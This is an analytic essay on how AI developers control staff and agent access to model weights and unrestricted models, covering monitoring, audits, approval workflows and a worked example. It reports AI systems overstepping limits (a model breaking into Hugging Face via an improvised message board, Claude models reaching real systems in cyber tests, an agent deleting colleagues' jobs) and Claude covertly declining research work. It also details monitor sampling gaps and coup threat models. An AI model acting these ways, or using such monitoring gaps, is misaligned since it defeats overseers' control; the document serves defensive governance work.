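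Anthropic plans to watch its staff more closely. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people and models. A wider programme to harden its internal systems is due by July 2027. In May, Anthropic said it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. The prototypes did not include physical security to match the network isolation.

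Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The company previously used RAND's second level as its standard for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, the company now aims for "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's third level is meant to stop roughly the same attackers, so it isn't clear from the name how far 2+ falls short of 3. The new standard probably doesn't cover an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

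OpenAI described its controls in a 2024 post about its research infrastructure. Access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, permissions could expire, and the research network could send data only to a list of approved destinations. OpenAI did not specify in the post which kinds of insiders it expected these controls to stop.

OpenAI's security commitments have been changing since then. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Before announcing that Astra had reached that threshold in cybersecurity, OpenAI temporarily slowed its work, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, to strengthen its monitoring and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. In August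 2026 it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent for risky actions, including during training. That monitoring is aimed mainly at the model rather than at staff. The model had become the more urgent worry after another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

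### How cloud companies handle customer data

Large technology firms already require staff to record a reason and get approval from several people when they need to see customers' data. An engineer at a cloud company may have to open a customer's files to repair a fault, but should not read them for any other reason.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox controls when the company's engineers can access a customer's data. An engineer has no permanent access and must submit a request that gives a reason. A Microsoft manager reviews the request, and then the customer decides. If the customer doesn't respond in time, the request expires. If the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited period, and the system keeps a record.

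Google Cloud offers similar approvals and can show customers a log of staff access with a reason for each entry, such as a support request from the customer. For some data, Google also lets customers keep control of the encryption key. Each request to use the key includes a reason code, and the customer's system can keep the data locked if the reason isn't on its list. Customers can therefore block access based on the reason, rather than only read the reason in a log afterward.

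Both companies make exceptions, such as for emergencies and legal demands. A request with a false reason can also be approved. But a customer who never asked for support has grounds to refuse a request that gives support as its reason.

AI companies can copy most of this system for model weights, but they have no customer to approve access. A bank deciding whether Microsoft can open its files has its own interest in refusing, and it doesn't share the engineer's deadline or manager. The person who approves access to weights is usually a colleague of the person asking. A company could get some of the same independence by giving the decision to a security team whose managers don't run the research.

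### What Linwei Ding took

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer charged in 2024, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. This is the clearest confirmed case of an employee stealing from an AI developer. He stole material describing Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them and the software that coordinates thousands of them. The charges did not involve model weights.

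According to prosecutors, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this for about a year before Google noticed. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as though he was there while he was in China. A limit designed to stop a one-terabyte file from leaving would not have caught a few pages at a time, and the badge scan shows that a control that relies on a second person can fail if that person does a colleague a favour.

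Much of an AI company's most valuable knowledge is similarly compact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's earlier method to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. A competitor who learned those methods could save years of work.

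A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. That know-how can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen visible to others. A 10,000-word explanation of a new training method takes up about 60 kilobytes, so it could be sent out in nine minutes under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. Someone who understood the method could also take it with them to a job at another company.

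Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal such insights. The experts they consulted thought that attacking through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures were highly feasible even for amateurs. The main defence is to divide knowledge among staff, more strictly at each security level, so that fewer people know the whole method. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Such restrictions would affect far more of a researcher's day than a locked-down server does. Some companies might therefore reasonably protect their weights much more heavily than their ideas, although access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

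### Whether the reason still matters

If the system won't let an engineer take out more than 1 per cent of the weights a year, she gains very little by lying about why she needs them. The limit applies whether or not her reason is true, so nobody has to judge it. Where such a limit works, requiring a statement of purpose adds little protection against theft of the whole file.

The stated purpose matters much more when the company has to lift the limit. Staff still have to install models in new data centres, and the approvers need to know the reason for a request before they release a complete copy. This purpose is unusually easy to check because a data centre is a physical place with a delivery schedule. The researcher who wants a second browser exploit can't offer such firm evidence. Once the approvers have confirmed the destination, software can block transfers of the copy to anywhere else.

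A stated purpose also gives each permission a natural end date, which helps keep the access list from growing back, as the NSA's did after Edward Snowden's leak.

Limits on outgoing data also don't affect what people do with the weights inside the company. A researcher with permission to train a model further could remove its refusals and leave the altered version on an internal server, where she could use it for another purpose. This wouldn't trigger an alarm on outgoing traffic because no data would leave the company. If her request had specified the model, the planned change and where she would store the result, a reviewer could compare the request with the log and find the unapproved version.

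Requiring a written purpose would have done much less to stop Linwei Ding, who could probably have given a plausible work reason for opening many of the files he copied. Asking researchers to justify every document they read would also slow them down, and few reviewers could check the reasons they gave. If a company can't do everything at once, it should first cap outgoing data, then require detailed reasons from the 20 or so people who can make complete copies of the weights.

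## Controlling staff use of unrestricted models

A cap on outgoing data can keep a thief from taking a whole model, but an employee who wants one dangerous answer can read it off the screen. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced attackers. Since no technical limit prevents this kind of misuse regardless of an employee's motives, the company has to decide who may use such a model and for what, and then check that staff follow those rules.

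### What developers disclose

Anthropic makes a helpful-only version of each of its production models. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), it uses these versions to measure capabilities, train its filters, and simulate users with dangerous knowledge in automated safety tests. It doesn't generally use them for coding or ordinary advice.

Anthropic's description amounts to a list of permitted purposes and doesn't specify which employees may use the models, who approves each use, when permission ends or whether anyone compares the prompts with the task. Anthropic is more specific about customers who are exempt from its biology and chemistry filters.

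| Question | Exempt customers | Staff using helpful-only models |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access? | Vetted organisations and, in large ones, only employees who need it | Not specified |
| For what? | A legitimate business need | Capability tests, filter training and other safety tests |
| Who approves it? | Anthropic, after manual vetting | Not specified |
| What happens afterwards? | Anthropic monitors use and looks for leaked access keys | Not specified for these models |

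One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Government users with security clearances form another large group, and the remaining exemptions cover a few hundred people. Until November 2025, Anthropic exempted large organisations as a whole. It now exempts individual employees, which is closer to need-to-know access.

In August, Anthropic published more about how it monitors internal use in general. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the details. When a model reasons at length in the most common agent software, one automated monitor reads its outputs for most internal users. A second reads prompts and outputs, but only for a quarter of the steps in which a coding agent might do something consequential. Anthropic also samples 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Staff then read about 50 sessions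 a week.

If an employee made 100 improper requests, all in the group sampled at 0.2 per cent, the chance that Anthropic would sample even one is about 18 per cent. The company does not monitor some non-coding use at all, although it logs most of that use. Someone who typed questions into a chat window and copied down the answers might therefore leave a record that nobody reads.

The monitors mainly look for misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving the user, sabotaging the task or weakening the company's security. A model that writes an attack for an employee to sell is doing what the user asked, so these monitors are unlikely to flag it. Anthropic's plan to search its development records for worrying behaviour by people as well as models, due by January 2027, may fill part of this gap.

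Filtering the alerts creates another weakness. According to thezvi, a second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold before anyone reads them, but in two cases it also discarded most of the alerts about real problems. A company where agents do so much of the work can't avoid using some filter like this, so it should sometimes read a few of the discarded alerts.

Other developers' public commitments are more general. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as requiring safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". They also quote Google DeepMind's framework as describing measures for internal use in which a model might undermine human control. Neither statement specifies who may use an unrestricted model or for what purpose. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on insider threats go beyond current industry practice. *AI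 companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises readers to assume that a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models unless it specifically says it can.

### Confirmed misuse

The best-known case of staff misuse involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, rather than an unrestricted model. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, without authorisation and had bypassed the company's review of such changes. It did not name the person.

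Three months earlier, a new instruction had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and prevent staff from changing the prompt without review.

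A system prompt is easy to edit, but one edit can affect millions of conversations. Edits should therefore be subject to the same two-person rule as changes to the code that protects model weights. If xAI had enforced such a rule after February, nobody could have made the May change alone.

Anthropic has confirmed a case that is closer to the misuse of an unrestricted model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. According to thezvi, it also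 reviewed the logs and considered the risk low.

Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip in April 2026, and Grok's users noticed the change to its prompt. Police misuse of databases was often discovered in a similar way. But outsiders would seldom notice a quiet request to a model, so the few public cases are weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

### Safeguards on by default

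A much larger problem, not caused by deliberate misuse, affected the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the biology filters and their logging for all traffic on those platforms. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges during those eleven months. Outside companies had vetted these people, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

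Anthropic later had another model search the raw transcripts for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were meant to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web doesn't report that anyone read the 757. If nobody did, Anthropic cleared them because of who the users were, a mistake that purpose checks are supposed to prevent.

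The case for safeguards by default is that "internal use" is too broad a category to justify removing a filter. By default, an engineer debugging a website and a contractor rating answers would use the same filtered model as the public. A biology tester could still get a temporary exemption from the one filter that blocks her evaluation. Logging would continue even with the filter off. If 50,000 people suddenly had exemptions, the company could tell from the number alone that something was wrong.

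Anthropic is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intends, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Stopping an employee who does this deliberately is harder, because the control has to distinguish her from a colleague with an exemption.

Strict defaults would slow some research, including research that makes models safer. In one experiment that Zvi Mowshowitz describes, Anthropic researchers wanted Claude to find new kinds of training data that make a model misbehave, so they could learn to defend against it. Claude would improve existing methods but not invent new ones. The researchers discovered this only three days later, when someone read its notes. Mowshowitz thought the refusal was reasonable, since the same methods could do harm, but said Claude should have refused openly.

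A researcher who has to request an exemption for every idea may abandon the unusual ones first, as some FBI agents may have done with searches. If the system requires details she doesn't have yet, she may learn to write vague reasons.

Staff might also go around the controls. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, warns security leaders that when they refuse requests to use AI agents, employees adopt the agents anyway and leave no records. He was writing about companies in general. At an AI developer, an employee can't easily set up a private copy of an unreleased model, but she could take her work to an openly available one with its refusals removed. The company would then know less about what she was doing, though she would be using a weaker model.

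These are good reasons to make exemptions quick and to grant them for a project instead of a prompt, but weaker reasons to leave safeguards off for everybody. Most employees don't need an unrestricted model, so they would lose nothing by keeping the safeguards on. The few who do need one could have a standing exemption for the length of an evaluation.

Companies can also tolerate delay when they consider a risk serious. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks it trains its models on, for roughly a month. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. An hour spent approving a month-long evaluation is a much smaller delay.

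### Senior insiders

The checks described so far depend on somebody above the employee wanting the rules enforced. A chief executive can order a subordinate to grant an exemption, fire a reviewer who objects, or decide that a log is too secret for the reviewer to see.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, sets out the most serious version of this worry. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group that controls the systems may no longer need them. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, someone could build a hidden loyalty into a model that others then adopt, or a few people could have exclusive access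 to abilities such as advanced hacking and military planning.

Exclusive access is the issue most closely related to unrestricted models. An ordinary model might refuse to help plan a coup, but a helpful-only version of the same model probably wouldn't. The argument depends on AI that is much more capable than a laboratory's internal chatbot, and much more widely used in government and the armed forces. It is fair to call that speculative, but rules that bind leaders are easier to adopt before the leaders have much to gain by breaking them.

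Secrecy makes misuse by senior staff easier to hide. Compartments keep dangerous material away from people who don't need it, but a leader who decides who joins a compartment can also exclude people who might object. The danger grows when a company keeps its best model to itself, because customers and most outside testers can't find out what the model can do. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, though Anthropic did disclose that the model existed.

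Restrictions on information can also affect people whose job is to find problems. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused the researchers of breaking its rules. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), they were safety staff who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and they answered the allegations in a public letter. The public can't easily judge who was right because the evidence includes the information in dispute, but an independent reviewer with permission to see it could.

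Anthropic's scaling policy sets out its commitments on dangerous capabilities. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry and does not describe what Anthropic already does.

The FBI's rules for approving sensitive searches are a partial model. The 2024 act that renewed Section 702 bars political appointees from taking part in approving the FBI's most sensitive searches, such as those for politicians and journalists, so a president's appointee can't approve a search for the president's opponents. But the approver isn't fully independent, because the deputy director, who approves these searches, works for a director the president chose.

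An AI company could adopt a stricter version. Requests from the chief executive or other senior managers to use an unrestricted model would go to someone they can't dismiss, promote or pay, such as a committee of outside directors with its own technical adviser. That reviewer would also receive the log. A committee would be too slow to handle requests from hundreds of researchers, but senior managers rarely run evaluations themselves, so they should make very few requests and the company could give them no standing access.

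### What the law requires

Two American state laws and a European code deal with internal use. The state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, have nearly the same wording, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers should also review whether their safeguards are adequate before they use a model extensively inside the company, and they must report on risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027.

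Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company that promised little and kept its promise could comply. California's law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It therefore covers the kind of risk an employee creates by using an unrestricted model to help build a biological weapon, but probably not the kind an employee creates by asking the model for a browser attack and selling the result.

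The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more explicit about insiders, but it binds only companies that sign it. It defines the use of a model to include use by the developer. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves, and must tell the European AI Office how they have used the model and describe their security measures. It is less clear whether the AI Act itself covers purely internal use.

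As Delaney and colleagues describe them, neither the state laws nor the code requires a company to record a purpose each time somebody uses a dangerous model. A regulator could still ask for evidence that would reveal whether the company does. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies report how many people have each type of access, how they vet staff, how many security violations they have found, and how much more help with dangerous tasks an internal model can give than a public one. They recommend putting this information in a confidential annex, because a public description of the controls would show a dishonest employee how to avoid them. The annex would keep the details from ordinary employees while still letting the regulator scrutinize senior ones.

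California's law also gives some protection to staff who report a leader. Large developers must provide a way for employees who work on catastrophic safety risks to report serious dangers anonymously. The company must share those reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. This helps only if an employee knows about the misuse, so somebody outside the leader's circle must be able to read the log.

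### Internal audit

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI developers could set one up. The auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions.

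The most important audits of staff use of unrestricted models are those of the company's systems, which would test whether access controls keep people out of unreleased models and whether logs record what they should. Gomez and colleagues expect such audits to rely mostly on ordinary IT and security skills, and to delay releases less than tests of a model's behaviour do. The results should also stay valid for longer, because access controls change more slowly than models. An audit of decision-making could examine who has the power to override a control and whether the board finds out.

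An auditor might have caught Anthropic's missing filters by sending one forbidden biology question through each route to the model, then checking whether the filter had blocked it and whether the log contained it. On the contractors' platforms, both checks would have failed on the first day. A review that relied only on the filter's log would have found nothing, because the setting had also turned off logging.

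An auditor who can read the prompts and outputs of unrestricted models is another insider with access to dangerous material. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to limit auditors' access, including different levels of access, secure rooms, time limits and caps on how much an auditor can retrieve. They see advantages in an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because using employees reduces the number of outsiders with access to secrets, while the specialists add expertise and some independence.

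Developers release a major model about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three of them. Automated checks could test filters and logs every hour, while a full review of who holds exemptions, and why, could happen every few months.

Keeping auditors independent is harder. Jonas Schuett, who made an early case for internal audit at AI developers in 2024, raised this problem for fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Reporting to the board helps less if the founder dominates it. Managers can also weaken an audit team by cutting its staff or rank, as happened at the FBI. The EU code requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but it lets each company decide who does the work.

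Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by August 2026. For that month's report, the company used one of its own models, Mythos 5, instead. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model flagged that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that it considered among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it, but kept the incident secret. A model can read far more records than a human auditor, but Anthropic trained this one and chose what it could see, so its review can't replace an independent one.

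### Agents that act for an employee

An AI agent often works with the login and permissions of the employee who started it. If she can read a thousand files and delete other people's experiments, so can the agent, even if its task needs only one file. The log may then show her name beside thousands of actions she never saw.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that agents at the company now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service. Anthropic would have rejected giving them that access a year earlier, but it considers its developers more productive as a result. It also acknowledges that the damage an agent could do keeps growing.

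According to thezvi's account of an incident in Anthropic's August report, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and old instructions let those agents skip permission checks. One agent deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident, before staff noticed and shut it down. Staff might not have noticed if the agent had only read files it didn't need.

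Insider-risk programmes may not cover AI models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that most American government definitions of an insider refer to a person. It recommends that agencies test AI models in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and specify which behaviour would lead to a model losing access. Those recommendations concern government agencies and their contractors, but an AI developer has a similar gap if its access rules apply only to named employees.

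Each agent should have its own identity and a recorded purpose, both linked to the employee who started it. For a browser evaluation, the record would list the model, the test machine, the files the agent may open and the date its access ends. Software could then stop the agent from opening the biology team's files, even if the researcher who started it may read them. Any agents it starts should have the same limits or narrower ones. The log should show which agent acted, for whom and for which task.

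The company must state these limits clearly to the agent as well as enforce them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it open. The models may have mistaken the real systems for simulated ones.

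Anthropic now asks all outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in each prompt. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the environment is set up wrongly. A separate monitor receives the same limits and ends the run if the agent breaks them. Anthropic says it also follows these practices internally. They amount to purpose-bound access for a cybersecurity agent, and the company could extend them to other work with unrestricted models.

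Requiring employees to record a purpose won't stop a dishonest employee from giving her agent a false one, and she could have another agent write a convincing justification. The company should therefore treat an employee and all the agents she runs as one person. If one of her agents asks for access to an unrestricted model, neither she nor another of her agents should be able to approve the request. The company still needs to monitor use after approval, but monitoring is not yet reliable. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

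## One request followed from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks for two weeks with an unrestricted version of an unreleased model, to measure how good it is at hacking. The example is invented, including all figures about the researcher and company, but each control in it addresses a failure that really happened.

The company first checks whether she may request access. She has passed a background check, works on cybersecurity evaluations, and is on a current list of people who may apply for this model, though she isn't on the list for biology. The NSA had no reliable list of its privileged users when Edward Snowden copied its files.

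Her place on last year's list doesn't carry over to the new model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies should govern internal use, recommends narrowing permissions as models become more capable and deciding which employees need each new system before its internal use begins. Everyone on the list also gets training on bribery and blackmail and a confidential way to report attempts at either, so that a researcher under threat can ask for help before she misuses her access. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report on both measures.

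### The written facts

She submits a weak justification first. The company returns it, and she writes an adequate one.

| | Weak | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cyber safety research | Evaluation 212, which the release committee ordered on 18 May: how often can the model write a working browser attack? |
| Why ordinary access won't do | The normal model refuses too much | With the cybersecurity filter off, the model refused 7 of 20 trial problems |
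| Material | Various targets | 200 stored problems, all based on flaws that browser makers have fixed, plus 300 exploratory prompts about the same flaws |
| Amount | As much as needed | 15 attempts at each stored problem, or 3,000 in all |
| Where the attacks go | Internal machines | Straight to an isolated test machine, which returns a score |
| End date | Ongoing | 14 June |

A reviewer couldn't use the weak version to identify a single improper prompt, even if it is honest. The FBI's old menu of reasons had the same defect. The adequate version contains facts that somebody else can look up, and it clearly rules out some prompts, such as one about a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

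Software can check some of these facts if they refer to other records. Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain in *Design for Least Privilege* that Google's staff attach a bug, ticket or customer case number to sensitive access. The number alone isn't enough, because it could belong to a real but unrelated case. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can check that they belong to the customer who opened the case. For evaluation 212, software can compare each prompt with the evaluation's list of 200 problems.

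### Which safeguard to remove

She has asked for a helpful-only model, which is a bigger step than switching off a filter. The cybersecurity filter has to come off either way, because with it on she would be measuring the wrong model. When the filter on Claude Fable 5 detects hacking work, an older model takes over, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as the older model on cybersecurity tests.

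Trained refusals don't always prevent testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models in those hacking tests ran without the usual filters but kept their safety training. For influence campaigns, however, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5, while the fully trained model still refused.

In the invented case, the model refused 7 of the 20 trial problems, so a low score could mean either that it can't write the attacks or that it won't. That ambiguity justifies using the helpful-only version. The biology and chemistry filters stay on, because a hacking test doesn't require removing them. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biology filters for eleven months because one setting removed them for everybody.

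### Approval, including the right to refuse

The approver works in the security team, understands browser attacks and doesn't report to anyone who is waiting for the result. A close colleague might approve the request as a favour, much as prosecutors say a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him. The approver opens the file on evaluation 212 and confirms that the committee ordered it, that the researcher is assigned to it and that browser makers have fixed all 200 flaws. He cuts the exploratory prompts from 300 to 100 so that reviewers can read every one.

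He must also be free to say no. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or "someone standing over their desk". They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals.

The company records every decision, whereas the FBI keeps only the requests that its deputy director approves.

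| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: "cyber safety research" | Returned | No facts to check |
| Same researcher: evaluation 212 | Granted, with 100 exploratory prompts instead of 300 | Reviewers must be able to read all of them |
| Web engineer: helpful-only model to debug a site | Refused | The ordinary model can do this |
| Research director: "to see what it can do" | Refused | No task; she can read the evaluation's results |

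An auditor can use this register to see whether the approver ever refuses anyone senior, and whether somebody has reworded a refused request until it passed. If the register contains no refusals after a year and 3,600 requests, the auditor should suspect that nobody was reading the requests.

### Two weeks of access

The software ends her access at midnight on 14 June. If she needs three more days, she has to list her remaining problems. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that the FBI's internal auditors found some staff had failed to renew expired approvals, so the company shouldn't rely on her to remember the date.

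Even during the two weeks, she gets the ordinary model unless she switches to the unrestricted one. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for outside security teams using Daybreak, its cybersecurity service. After approval, users still have to enable Daybreak for a request before the model refuses less, and in OpenAI's coding app the switch is off by default. Customers must also use the workspace or project named in their approval.

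Two AI companies already limit how long staff can use helpful-only models, according to the Future of Life Institute's survey *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). Both reported that staff had to apply for access and have a legitimate research need. One also reported logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. Thirty days would be too short if reviewers read the logs only once a quarter.

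The log in the invented case records every prompt, answer and agent command, and every attack the researcher opens on the test machine. It runs separately from the filters and covers every route to the model. The FBI's search system left one route unrecorded, and nobody could later check how staff had used it.

Someone also has to read the log soon enough and know whom to tell. In late May 2026, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that July, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and using an improvised message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the intrusion came on 19 July. Anthropic's review of its own hacking tests covered 141,006 runs and found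 all three incidents by the second day, but the earliest had happened in April.

For evaluation 212, software compares every prompt with the list of problems and every command with the list of permitted machines. Reviewers read everything that doesn't match, all 100 exploratory prompts, every attack the researcher opened, and a small random sample of the rest. The FBI, by contrast, checked its log only after an allegation, so nobody read Robert Hanssen's searches for his own address.

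The reviewers should include someone who does similar work. Google sends reviews of emergency overrides to the team concerned, because colleagues can recognise even well-disguised misuse. A central team searches for outside intruders, since it can see patterns across the company and set traps that few people know about. An AI company could have both groups read the exploratory prompts, so that a friend on the researcher's team isn't the only reader.

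### Three prompts that don't match

On 9 June, the software flags three prompts about a browser's current version, which isn't in the set. A reviewer asks her about them that afternoon.

If she copied the wrong version number into a script, she corrects it and carries on. FBI lawyers have a "fast track" for people whose only violations are three or fewer searches with typing errors, in which they recommend a finding of no negligence without a long investigation. The company still deletes any working attacks that the three prompts produced, because an attack on the current browser is dangerous whatever her reason for requesting it.

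If she has no good explanation, the company suspends her access to the unrestricted model that day and preserves the log. Jack Teixeira's superiors, by contrast, told him to stop looking into intelligence but left his access in place. The company also sets a deadline of five working days for the inquiry, because FBI employees seem to have dreaded months of waiting as much as the penalty. If the inquiry finds that she wanted the attacks for herself, the company fires her and tells the browser's maker and the police.

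Managers should have a personal stake in compliance too. Since October 2023, the FBI has assessed the heads of its field offices each year on how they handle compliance with surveillance law, and the results affect their bonuses and chances of promotion. The inspector general couldn't determine whether this had reduced violations, though witnesses said the required meetings kept leaders informed.

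### What it costs

Suppose the company handles 300 requests a month, and each takes 15 minutes to write and 10 minutes to approve. The total is 300 × 25 = 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours, which is less than one full-time job. Writing takes researchers 75 of those hours, and approval takes approvers 50. If 100 researchers make three requests each, each of them writes for 45 minutes a month.

Many requests will be for routine work, such as rerunning the same tests on each new version of a model. The company could give projects like this a standing approval. Suppose 240 of the 300 requests belong to 20 such projects. Each project needs a fuller description, which takes 45 minutes to write and 30 to approve every month. After that, a researcher needs two minutes per request to enter the project number and confirm that the task is within the project's limits.

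| | Separate approvals | Standing approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Individual requests, 25 minutes each | 300, or 125 hours | 60, or 25 hours |
| Project descriptions, 75 minutes each | None | 20, or 25 hours |
| Entries under a project, 2 minutes each | None | 240, or 8 hours |
| Total | 125 hours | 58 hours |

The company saves 67 hours, but 240 of the requests now get no independent review in advance. A dishonest member of an approved project only has to enter the project's number to get access. An honest team approved to test old flaws may also start testing new ones during the month, and no one has to record the change until the next renewal. Standing approval is therefore safest where software can enforce the limits, as it can with a fixed list of problems.

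The company could use the saved time for reviews. At 10 minutes a session, reviewers could read about 400 sessions in 67 hours, or one in six if the routine projects produce 2,400 a month. Assuming they recognised misuse whenever they saw it, they would have about an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten improper sessions. If there were only one improper session, the chance of finding it would be 17 per cent. Standing approval is therefore a reasonable trade-off when the concern is repeated misuse, but a poor one when someone wants to carry out a single attack.

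Waiting for approval could take up much more time than the paperwork. If each of the 300 requests took a full working day to approve, and the researchers could do nothing else while they waited, the company would lose 2,400 hours a month. Most researchers would have other work, so the real loss would be smaller, but a company that wants to save time should still shorten the wait first. Approval can take much longer than a day, and some requests to the FBI's deputy director waited for months.

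### How staff might respond

Nobody seems to have published a study of how researchers at AI companies respond to controls like these. The closest evidence comes from the FBI and is mixed. Some witnesses feared that colleagues were avoiding useful searches, but most of the agents and analysts who spoke to the inspector general accepted the need for reviews, and some said that answering reviewers' questions was not a significant burden. The intelligence agencies' latest transparency report attributes the low number of searches partly to "individual caution", according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*. That phrase could cover agents who search carefully as well as agents who are discouraged from making useful searches.

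Some security specialists outside OpenAI told the company that its models refused legitimate questions that an attacker might also ask. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company added tiers to its programme for trusted users, so that people who passed stricter checks could use a less restricted model. The specialists' complaints were about refusals, so they are weak evidence about forms and approvals, but they do suggest that people whose work looks suspicious want a dependable way to get permission.

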